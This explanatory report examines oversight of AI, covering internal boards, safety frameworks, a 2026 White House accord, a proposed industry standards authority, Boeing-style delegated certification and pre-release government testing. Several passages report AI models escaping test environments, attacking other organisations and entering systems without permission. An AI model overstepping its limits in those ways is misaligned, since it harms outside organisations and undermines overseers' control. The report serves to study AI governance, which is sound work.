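# Oversight Bodies and Monitoring as Safeguards Against AI Harms, and Their Limits

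## What oversight of AI is and why it is proposed

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking how organisations build and use AI systems, and getting them to correct problems. Company boards, hired auditors, government regulators and courts all do some of this work. Oversight matters most where hospitals, employers, welfare offices and armies rely on AI, and for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), whose failures can hurt people far from the company that made them.

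An oversight body is a group with a mandate to examine how an organisation builds or uses an AI system and to demand changes. It may be part of a company, a private firm, a state body or an international one. Monitoring means continually collecting and checking information about a system while people use it. A safeguard is any measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe, such as an oversight body, a monitoring programme or a password. The organisation that builds a system is its developer, and the one that uses it on real people or tasks is its deployer, though one firm can be both.

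A high-stakes use of AI is one in which an error can deprive someone of life, liberty, health, income or basic rights, or can harm many people at once. The US government has a similar category, "high-impact" AI, for its own agencies. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies the term when AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, civil rights, access to housing or credit, or health. Whether a use qualifies depends partly on how heavily the decision relies on the AI, which can be disputed. Under guidance from the federal personnel office (OPM), *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, human oversight alone does not take a use out of the category, but a use is generally excluded if an official independently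 reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Agencies that want to avoid the extra duties attached to high-impact AI therefore have a reason to overstate how thoroughly their officials review its output.

### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control, which laws and standards often treat as the same thing. Control acts before or during operation, is part of running the system, and aims to prevent failure. For example, a hospital infusion pump with a fixed maximum dose delivers no more than that dose, whoever presses the button. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and management. It finds failures, repairs them, or gives people reasons to avoid future ones. A bank exercises oversight when it spots a fraudulent payment a day late and reverses it. The customer recovers the money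 only because this kind of harm is reversible.

The distinction between control and oversight is not always clear. An inspector at the end of a factory line exercises control if counted as part of the line, and oversight otherwise. Manheim and Homewood let management choose, provided it states its choice. More importantly, they argue that oversight prevents nothing by itself. For example, red-teaming, in which experts attack a model before release to find its weaknesses, is a form of oversight, but it can help prevent harm only if someone then alters the model or restricts its use.

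Other writers use the words differently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts real-time correction as human oversight, for example when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-generated report on a patient. Whichever term is used, it matters whether an oversight body has control, meaning the power to prevent or stop an action, or can only review the action later.

### The case for institutions

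Why not leave all this to developers and their customers? The argument for separate institutions has four premises.

People harmed by an AI system often cannot inspect it. A job applicant rejected because of a software score does not see the score or the model that produced it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person misjudged by an inferred profile bears the consequences and "may never learn why". People harmed this way are often not the developer's customers either, so they cannot take their business elsewhere.

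Developers know far more about their systems than anyone else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though part of the fall may reflect changes to the indicators and the set of companies. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effect. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, which suggests that companies can disclose much more, at least if they sell mainly to other businesses.

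AI developers do not bear all the costs of the harm their systems cause. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and a firm has little private reason to prevent one. The problem is worse when buyers cannot judge safety. In the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, buyers cannot tell a sound car from a bad one, so they will not pay extra for a sound one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in AI, where careless developers can make the same safety claims as careful ones while spending less on safety work.

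Some of the evidence is rightly confidential; otherwise, compulsory publication might be enough. A detailed account of how a model could help someone build a biological weapon would itself help that person, and customer data and trade secrets deserve protection too. Much of the remaining evidence means little to a reader without training. So someone with expertise has to examine the evidence in confidence and publish a conclusion that outsiders can trust. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) explains why the developer is badly placed to do this by noting that we do not let pharmaceutical firms approve their own drugs.

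Together, the premises establish a need for an independent examiner with access, but not that the examiner will do the job well. Scott, in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, recounts the economist Friedrich Hayek's objection that regulators could never know enough about a market to intervene effectively. The premise that developers have superior knowledge gives this objection some force here, since that gap makes a regulator desirable but also makes its job hard. The premises also don't settle which institution should act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* starts from much the same facts and concludes that the law must make firms liable for the damage where external costs are large and ignorance is deep, which leaves much of the work to courts.

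Older industries have faced these conditions for decades, and Brundage and colleagues draw on several. The closest match is financial auditing, in which outside auditors read confidential books and publish an opinion that investors rely on. Brundage and colleagues blame the failures at Enron and Wirecard on auditors who depended on a few large clients for most of their revenue. They add that the public still believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, which auditors do not promise. In the food industry, inspectors test at several stages. A single failure can spread distrust across companies, as the Chinese milk scandal did in 2008, and that distrust can last for years. Aviation combines design approval before flight with mandatory incident reports and, in some cases, criminal liability. Its record is strong, but the Boeing 737 MAX disasters showed what can happen when a manufacturer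 certifies too much of its own work.

AI changes faster than all three. An approved aircraft design stays much the same for years, but developers alter AI systems so often that Brundage and colleagues estimate an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

### Five links between a fault and a remedy

Scott, following earlier work on risk regulation, says any system of control consists of a standard, a way to monitor whether it is met, and action to correct what falls short. Gaube and colleagues detail what this requires of human overseers: they need the right information, must notice and interpret it, and must have the authority, the skill and a workable way to act. Together, these accounts give a chain of five links: a standard exists, information reaches the overseer, the overseer recognises the problem, someone decides to act, and the action comes in time.

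A hypothetical hospital installs an AI tool in its emergency department to sort arriving patients by urgency, but the tool rates some patients with worsening asthma as able to wait. This fault is realistic. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on written cases. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the tool advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department, and 28 of those 33 responses involved asthma. The test covered only two emergency conditions, and the tool missed none of four textbook emergencies such as stroke. Results for other tools are milder. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of studies in general practice, found that tools underestimated the urgency of between 2% and 17.2%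 of cases, with no serious adverse event attributed to AI triage.

The hospital first needs a standard that limits missed emergencies in particular, set by comparison with its own nurses' performance. If it asks only for good average accuracy, the tool may pass, because emergencies are a small share of arrivals. ChatGPT Health was right on 93% of semi-urgent responses and 48% of emergency ones. A ban on all errors would be useless, since people err as well. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, a study protocol, gives mis-triage rates of 14.5% to 33% under ordinary triage systems. Legislators can also leave a standard missing. The EU has put off its rules for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. That delay became law on 27 July 2026, according to a law firm's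 briefing, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Suppose the hospital has its limit, and a man with asthma goes home after being told to wait. That night an ambulance takes him to a different hospital. The first hospital's log shows only a non-urgent patient who left, so its safety officer won't learn about the emergency unless someone connects the two records. The developer may have similar complaints from other hospitals but no duty to pass them on. Regulators can face a harder version of this problem with AI that companies use only internally. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a regulator can't compel a company to supply certain facts until it shows that the system falls under its authority, but it needs those facts to show this.

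Suppose the overseers do learn of four such patients in two months. Asthma can worsen quickly, so each case has an innocent explanation, and the pattern appears only when someone compares all four. The tool's explanations may not help. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health's output flagged a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A hurried reviewer might accept that reasoning. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) extends the concern to systems that far exceed their overseers' ability to evaluate them, arguing on theoretical grounds that several checks then fail together because they all depend on that ability.

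The safety officer sees the pattern, but only the clinical governance committee can suspend the tool. Waiting times have fallen since the tool arrived, and the developer replies that four cases prove little. The committee votes to ask for another three months of data, a decision every member could defend.

The committee suspends the tool on a Monday, three days after the fifth patient came in. The suspension protects later patients, but this last step of oversight comes too late for the fifth, and unlike the bank, the hospital cannot reverse the loss. A failure at any earlier step would have allowed the same harm, and a second safeguard would have helped only if it did not fail at the same step.

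A control could have been quicker, such as a hospital rule sending anyone with low blood oxygen straight to a nurse, whatever the tool's rating. But someone has to choose the threshold in advance, and a threshold of 92% would have missed the asthma patient in the written test, whose oxygen level was 93 to 94%.

### The bodies that oversee

In most wealthy countries, according to Scott, legislatures write the rules, a mix of departments, agencies and private bodies monitors compliance, and courts hold the formal power to punish. The United States is unusual in often giving all three functions to a single agency.

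| Body | Source of authority | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|
| Company board or committee | Company law and the firm's own charter | Halt a release or dismiss the managers responsible |
| Outside auditor | A contract, or a law that requires an audit | Refuse to vouch for the company, and publish why where the terms allow |
| Industry body | Agreement among member firms | Expel a member or withdraw its certificate |
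| Regulator | Statute | Fine a company or bar a system from the market |
| Ombudsman or court | Statute or constitution | An ombudsman can investigate and recommend a remedy; a court can order one |
| International body | Treaty or agreement between states | Inspect or set binding rules, where states have consented |

These are the most that oversight bodies can do, and many do less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded AI companies on whether they have a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety, and only OpenAI and the Korean firm Naver scored above 25%. Anthropic instead has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which provides some oversight from outside the board. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a risk profile from the US standards agency NIST both call for independent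 assessors under specified conditions, but that general risk standards offer little guidance on how to secure real independence. To oversee governments' own use of AI, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes audit units inside US agencies, backed by inspectors general and Congress's audit office. All of these would need more technical staff.

### Three views of its worth

Brundage and colleagues, among others, consider outside oversight indispensable. A developer that judges whether its own model is safe also profits from releasing it, and good intentions do not remove that conflict. They can cite tests by government institutes in Britain and the United States, which found safety problems in models before release that the developers then fixed. These results are good evidence that outsiders catch things insiders miss, but they are little help in estimating how much outsiders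 miss. Several of the paper's contributors also work at organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have a stake in the answer.

Other critics fear that oversight can give false comfort. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is formally included but lacks the time, evidence or authority to judge independently. Manheim and Homewood warn that undocumented claims of oversight look no different from "safety-washing", a show of caution without the substance. Poor oversight is worse than none only if people drop other precautions because of it, or if blame falls on a reviewer who could not have prevented the harm. Both are easy to imagine in the hospital, where a nurse who would once have checked again may trust a tool because a committee approved it. These critics propose testing whether reviewers can actually slow or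 stop a system, which would make oversight more demanding.

The remaining camp holds that oversight does more harm than good. In a memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget tells US agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and adopt AI faster. Brundage and colleagues concede that audits will always cost something, and that firms which submit to them may lose ground to firms which do not. Manheim and Homewood allow that some uses, such as a text adventure game, arguably need no oversight at all. Delay can also harm people. If a triage tool makes fewer dangerous errors than nurses do, an extra year of review leaves patients with the worse service for that year. Yet the same memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact AI before use, monitor it afterwards and shut down what falls short, unless a senior official grants a waiver. Even within this camp, then, the dispute is over which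 uses have high enough stakes to need oversight. For the triage tool, that depends on how often it misses a sick patient whom a nurse would have caught, which the hospital can learn only by monitoring both.

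## Oversight inside companies and by industry bodies

In the triage example, the safety officer who saw the pattern and the committee that asked for three more months of data all worked for the hospital. Most oversight of AI likewise happens within a single organization. At a company that builds frontier models, a safety team tests a new model and finds a risk, such as that it gives real help to someone breaking into computer networks. A committee or a senior executive judges whether the risk is acceptable. Someone then has the power to delay, restrict or cancel the release.

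Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test models for a list of dangerous capabilities and report to a Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision. A board committee can review it and ask for information, and the board may reverse it. The advisory group can't stop a release, even though it knows the risk best. The board can, but it relies largely on the chief executive's staff to tell it about the risk in time.

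It helps to ask who appoints an internal overseer, who informs them and who can dismiss them. A safety lead is in a weak position if the head of product hired them, briefs them and can fire them, even if everyone is sincere. A director whom shareholders can't remove is in a stronger position, but may still never learn of an issue that needs a decision.

Executives are sometimes warned about security problems before harm occurs. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about inadequate security around the company's models. Months later, models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The executives had told the employees that the tests needed to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released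 on time. Outside researchers also found security flaws, which OpenAI at first dismissed. The company says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, says that some staff had raised concerns about security practices before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

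The two employees' warning is more convincing in hindsight than it may have been at the time, because executives at a large company hear many warnings and most of the feared events never happen. But the people weighing this one also had a release date to meet, and they could easily have sought a second opinion from someone who didn't.

### Safety frameworks

After the 2024 AI safety summit in Seoul, 12 companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced systems. To assess what the frameworks commit each company to do, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge.

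Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company gave a figure for the risk it would tolerate or named a capability level at which it would pause development. Much of the wording leaves the company discretion, and it is often unclear who has a veto.

OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

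There is a decent argument for keeping the frameworks somewhat loose, because tests for dangerous capabilities are new and a company that bound itself to a badly chosen threshold might end up halting a harmless model or releasing a harmful one. But looseness is a problem when laws rely on the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly uses them to hold companies to account and includes them in reporting requirements. A law that requires a company to follow its own framework also gives the company a reason to keep that framework vague.

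### Three boards

The board that ran OpenAI in 2023 had about as much formal power as an internal overseer can have. It belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, and no investor could vote its members out. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days, Altman was reinstated and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

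One of the three, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for OpenAI and found in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority, that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal, and that the cause was a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety. The affair shows that a board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if the staff and the main investor can make the company unworkable, though it was not a clear case of a board stopping a dangerous model. The directors also explained almost nothing about their decision, which left employees with few reasons to support them.

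OpenAI has since given its overseers firmer backing. When it restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured terms that let the board's safety and security committee require changes, up to halting a release. A public official can now object if OpenAI ignores the committee. The committee was in place when the models attacked outside organisations in 2026, but its power to halt releases could not prevent the damage because those models were still in testing.

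Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board with far less authority. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and within ten days Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans for Taser drones in schools. Nine of the 12 board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

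Axon had appointed the board, decided what to bring to it and kept the right to ignore its advice. The resignations may have led to the pause, but members can resign only once. The board's earlier success did not last either. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras with face recognition.

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, to avoid both weaknesses. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors after consulting it. The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. Anthropic says the Trust reached that majority in April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The trustees cannot block a model themselves, but they can pick directors who might do so and who could replace the chief executive.

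A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presents this as a failsafe in case the experiment goes wrong, but it also gives the final say to the people with the most money at stake, if enough of them agree. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for a share listing, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Directors who held back a major model at that valuation would face pressure from shareholders and from employees who own shares, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. It is unclear how the Trust would fare in such a dispute.

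### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, xAI's Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

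*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes passages from the short text in which the signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and commit to four layers of controls and audits. They set no dates in September; those came from a meeting on 3 December between the companies and the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the list that the White House published that evening, in which SpaceX, which now owns xAI, replaces it.

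| Layer | What each company promises | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
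| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that someone fixes the problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The design's one strength is that the board committee hears separately from the people who run the controls and the people who check them, so management is no longer its only source of information. A second source would have been useful to OpenAI's directors in 2023.

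The timetable is weaker than the design. Each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine, so the two may sign a contract before anyone has written down what counts as a pass. The companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits, and they promise only to aim for a meeting of the board committee.

The accord is voluntary. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Semafor's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls it "nonbinding". The signatories do accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the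 work as finished. A company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and an uncomfortable meeting with the task force. That may be enough to make companies keep easy promises, such as forming a team, but it is much less likely to be enough when an auditor advises delaying a product worth billions.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) criticizes the accord for a different gap. It calls for independent assessment without defining who qualifies to do it, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise, one with a thorough examination and the other with a narrow review by a firm that helped design the controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and reports that state what the assessor left out. Desai is also chief executive of Schellman,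 which sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from a rule requiring them. The article discloses this interest.

The criticism still holds. The third promise requires a company to partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the signatories can decide for themselves what "independent" means. The word is just as vague in the fourth promise. Under US stock exchange rules, a director who owns a large block of the company's shares can count as independent. Such a director doesn't risk losing a job at the company, but their wealth depends on its next release.

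### A standards authority without a state behind it

Three of the signatories may soon fill in some of these definitions themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by the technology news outlet The Information that the three companies hope to launch a body with that tentative name by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Later reports add that it would certify outside auditors and write common rules for pre-release tests and incident reports. The companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules. They first wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order to create one did not win enough support inside the administration.

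*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) says companies' voluntary audits of themselves are often ignored, and notes a gap between the principles firms announce and what they do. It argues for standing boards to set audit standards. If one body certified auditors for the whole industry, a developer could no longer pick the most lenient firm and present its audit as independent.

The planned authority is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members. It examines firms, demands documents, and punishes misconduct with fines, suspensions and bans.

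The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) gets its power from federal law. In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. Later legislation required nearly every broker that deals with the public to join such an association, which in practice means FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels therefore cannot continue in that business independently. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its officers. On FINRA's board, governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it.

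Two court rulings have limited FINRA's enforcement powers. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not go to court to collect its fines, so its main threat is exclusion from the business. In 2024 another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power without supervision.

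Even with all this, FINRA misses things. A committee of its board reported in 2009 that several sources had warned staff between 2003 and 2005 that the financier Allen Stanford's certificates of deposit might be a fraud. The certificates were fraudulent, and investors had put about $7 billion into the scheme by the time it ended in 2009.

An AI authority without a statute could not threaten to shut a developer out of the market. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave and go on selling the same model to the same customers. Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which signed the accord, are not among the reported founders, and no one could make them join. With no agency to approve the rules, the founders could set them at the level they already meet, or make them so costly that smaller rivals could not comply. The members also could not easily punish an outsider, because competitors who jointly shun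 a firm risk breaking competition law unless a public authority supervises them. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a non-member broker without giving the broker a hearing.

Industry bodies have sometimes worked well with less legal authority than FINRA has. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects plants, grades them and shows chief executives how their plants compare. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that this peer pressure improved safety, because every operator knew that another accident at any plant could end the industry. But he also thought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was important, since it could shut a plant if persuasion failed.

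AI developers share the nuclear operators' fear of a disaster at another company, because it would probably lead to strict regulation of them all. But they have no equivalent of the commission, and they compete for the same customers, whereas most power companies in 1979 were the only supplier in their area and lost little by helping a neighbour.

### Boeing and delegated certification

Boeing's experience shows that a statute may not be enough to make internal oversight independent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify every new airliner in the United States, has long delegated part of that work to manufacturers. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted on the FAA's behalf. They owed a duty to the FAA, but Boeing selected them, paid them and managed their careers.

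The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

In its September 2020 findings, the House of Representatives' transportation committee blamed mistaken technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this and did not tell the agency. In 2013 Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe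 it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee representing the FAA agreed.

The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees with delegated powers who answered, 39% said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS until after the first crash. When an agency delegates detailed work, it can lose the knowledge it needs to recognize problems in that work.

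In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each employee whom a manufacturer nominates to act on the agency's behalf. It also introduced penalties for managers who interfere with those employees and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still affect the employees' pay and their ranking for layoffs.

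Delegation has continued nonetheless. The FAA took back the final inspection of individual 737 MAX aircraft from Boeing in 2019, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of that work, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. FAA staff can therefore compare Boeing's inspections with their own and see whether standards slip.

An AI company's safety team today is in a weaker position than Boeing's delegated employees were before the reforms, because those employees had a legal duty to a public agency that could ask them questions.

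### What insiders do better

Governments keep delegating oversight to companies partly because of cost. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An AI regulator would face similar costs and would have to outbid AI developers for the same few specialists.

Insiders are also faster. An engineer who sees a model probing a network it should not touch can stop the test within minutes, while an outsider first has to learn that the test exists. From the first training run onward, insiders have access that outsiders rarely get, including to models the company never releases. They also understand the particular system, including its history and patched-over weaknesses, better than a visiting expert can in a few weeks.

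A Boeing pilot found the slow reaction six years before the first crash, and OpenAI employees raised the alarm months before the attacks. Both companies had the information they needed, but it did not reach someone with both the power and the will to act on it. Anthropic itself reported the four intrusions by its models.

Banking offers one way to protect such people. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, published principles in 2015 saying that only a bank's board or its risk committee should approve the dismissal of the chief risk officer. The bank should then disclose the departure publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A chief executive can still remove a risk officer, but has to explain the decision to people who may side with the officer. The companies that signed the accord could adopt the same rule for the heads of the safety teams they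 have promised to form by 31 December. This would cost them almost nothing and need no new law, although without a public supervisor the explanation would go only to the board.

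## Testing and approval before a system is used

A company's safety team can advise against a release, but the company still decides. An approval gate gives that decision to an outside reviewer. If the hospital's triage tool had needed approval, its developer would first have sent the reviewer the tool and evidence for it, including test results and a description of the patients they came from. The reviewer would then have tested the tool against a standard, such as a maximum share of emergencies that it may rate as able to wait, preferably on cases the developer had never seen. The reviewer would then have allowed the tool, refused it, or allowed it within limits, perhaps for every complaint except breathing trouble.

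If approval is binding, the developer may not sell the system until the reviewer agrees. Under voluntary early access, the developer lets the reviewer test the system for a while and may then release it whatever the tests found. The tests can be identical, and the difference is noticeable only when the results are bad. A reviewer whose approval is required can then block release until the developer fixes the system, whereas a voluntary reviewer can only ask the developer to wait and fix it.

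Binding approval biases regulators toward caution, as critics of drug regulation have complained for decades. The public blames a regulator for approving a harmful product, but rarely hears about the patients who would have done better with a product it delayed.

### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union has passed binding requirements that high-risk AI must meet before sale, but they do not apply yet. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that the rules for stand-alone systems, in areas such as hiring, credit, education and the courts, were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. They were postponed until 2 December 2027, and after the postponement the rules for AI inside regulated products will start on 2 August 2028.

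Even after the AI Act's requirements take effect, few stand-alone systems will face an outside reviewer. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, will do its own assessment and sign a declaration that the tool meets the requirements. Outside assessors will mainly review products that already needed outside assessment, and some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features. The delay also has a lasting effect, because a system already on the market when the rules start is largely exempt until its design changes significantly. A vendor that sells a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 may therefore avoid the requirements for years.

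### Early access to frontier models

Neither the United States nor Britain has a binding gate for frontier models. Both rely on developers to let government testers in.

In the United States, AI models are tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the standards agency NIST. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

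Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions is a sensible way to learn what a model could do for someone who gets past its refusals. But it can't show how hard that is, so testers also need the version the public will use.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second route, for models that could help attackers break into computer systems. Anthropic had announced such a model, Claude Mythos, in April and limited access to a small group of trusted partners. Under the order, developers can offer the government access to the most capable models for 30 days before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump called off a signing ceremony for an earlier version on 21 May, saying he did not want to get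 in the way of America's lead over China, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026).

Thirty days is plenty of time for automated tests but tight for slower work, such as a long search for ways around the safeguards. If a tester finds a serious problem on day 28, the developer has two days to fix it before the planned release.

The order's scope is also narrow. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), federal agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold for which models are covered. The National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models cross it. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous biological virus might not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

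Developers can decline to take part. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licences, preclearance or permits for AI models. The White House said on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and called that level of intervention government overreach. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that companies could still release powerful models.

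Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, which suggests they expected to take part. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but points to the institutions it creates, including the NSA's classified tests and a government-run review period. Congress would find it easier to make reviews compulsory once the staff and tests existed.

Some critics already think the government has too much discretion. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that the NSA's freedom to choose models could let officials "weaponize" the policy against companies they were in conflict with, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the administration. A power to block releases would make such abuse more damaging. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help guard against it.

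The criteria were not public. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, urged Trump to publish the review framework, including its standards, requirements and structure. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers and could lead to capture, in which an overseer serves the interests of those it oversees.

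It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train a model on them and attackers could learn from them. Secrecy is harder to defend for the rules of the review process, because if those are hidden, outsiders cannot tell whether a model released after a review did well or its developer ignored the results.

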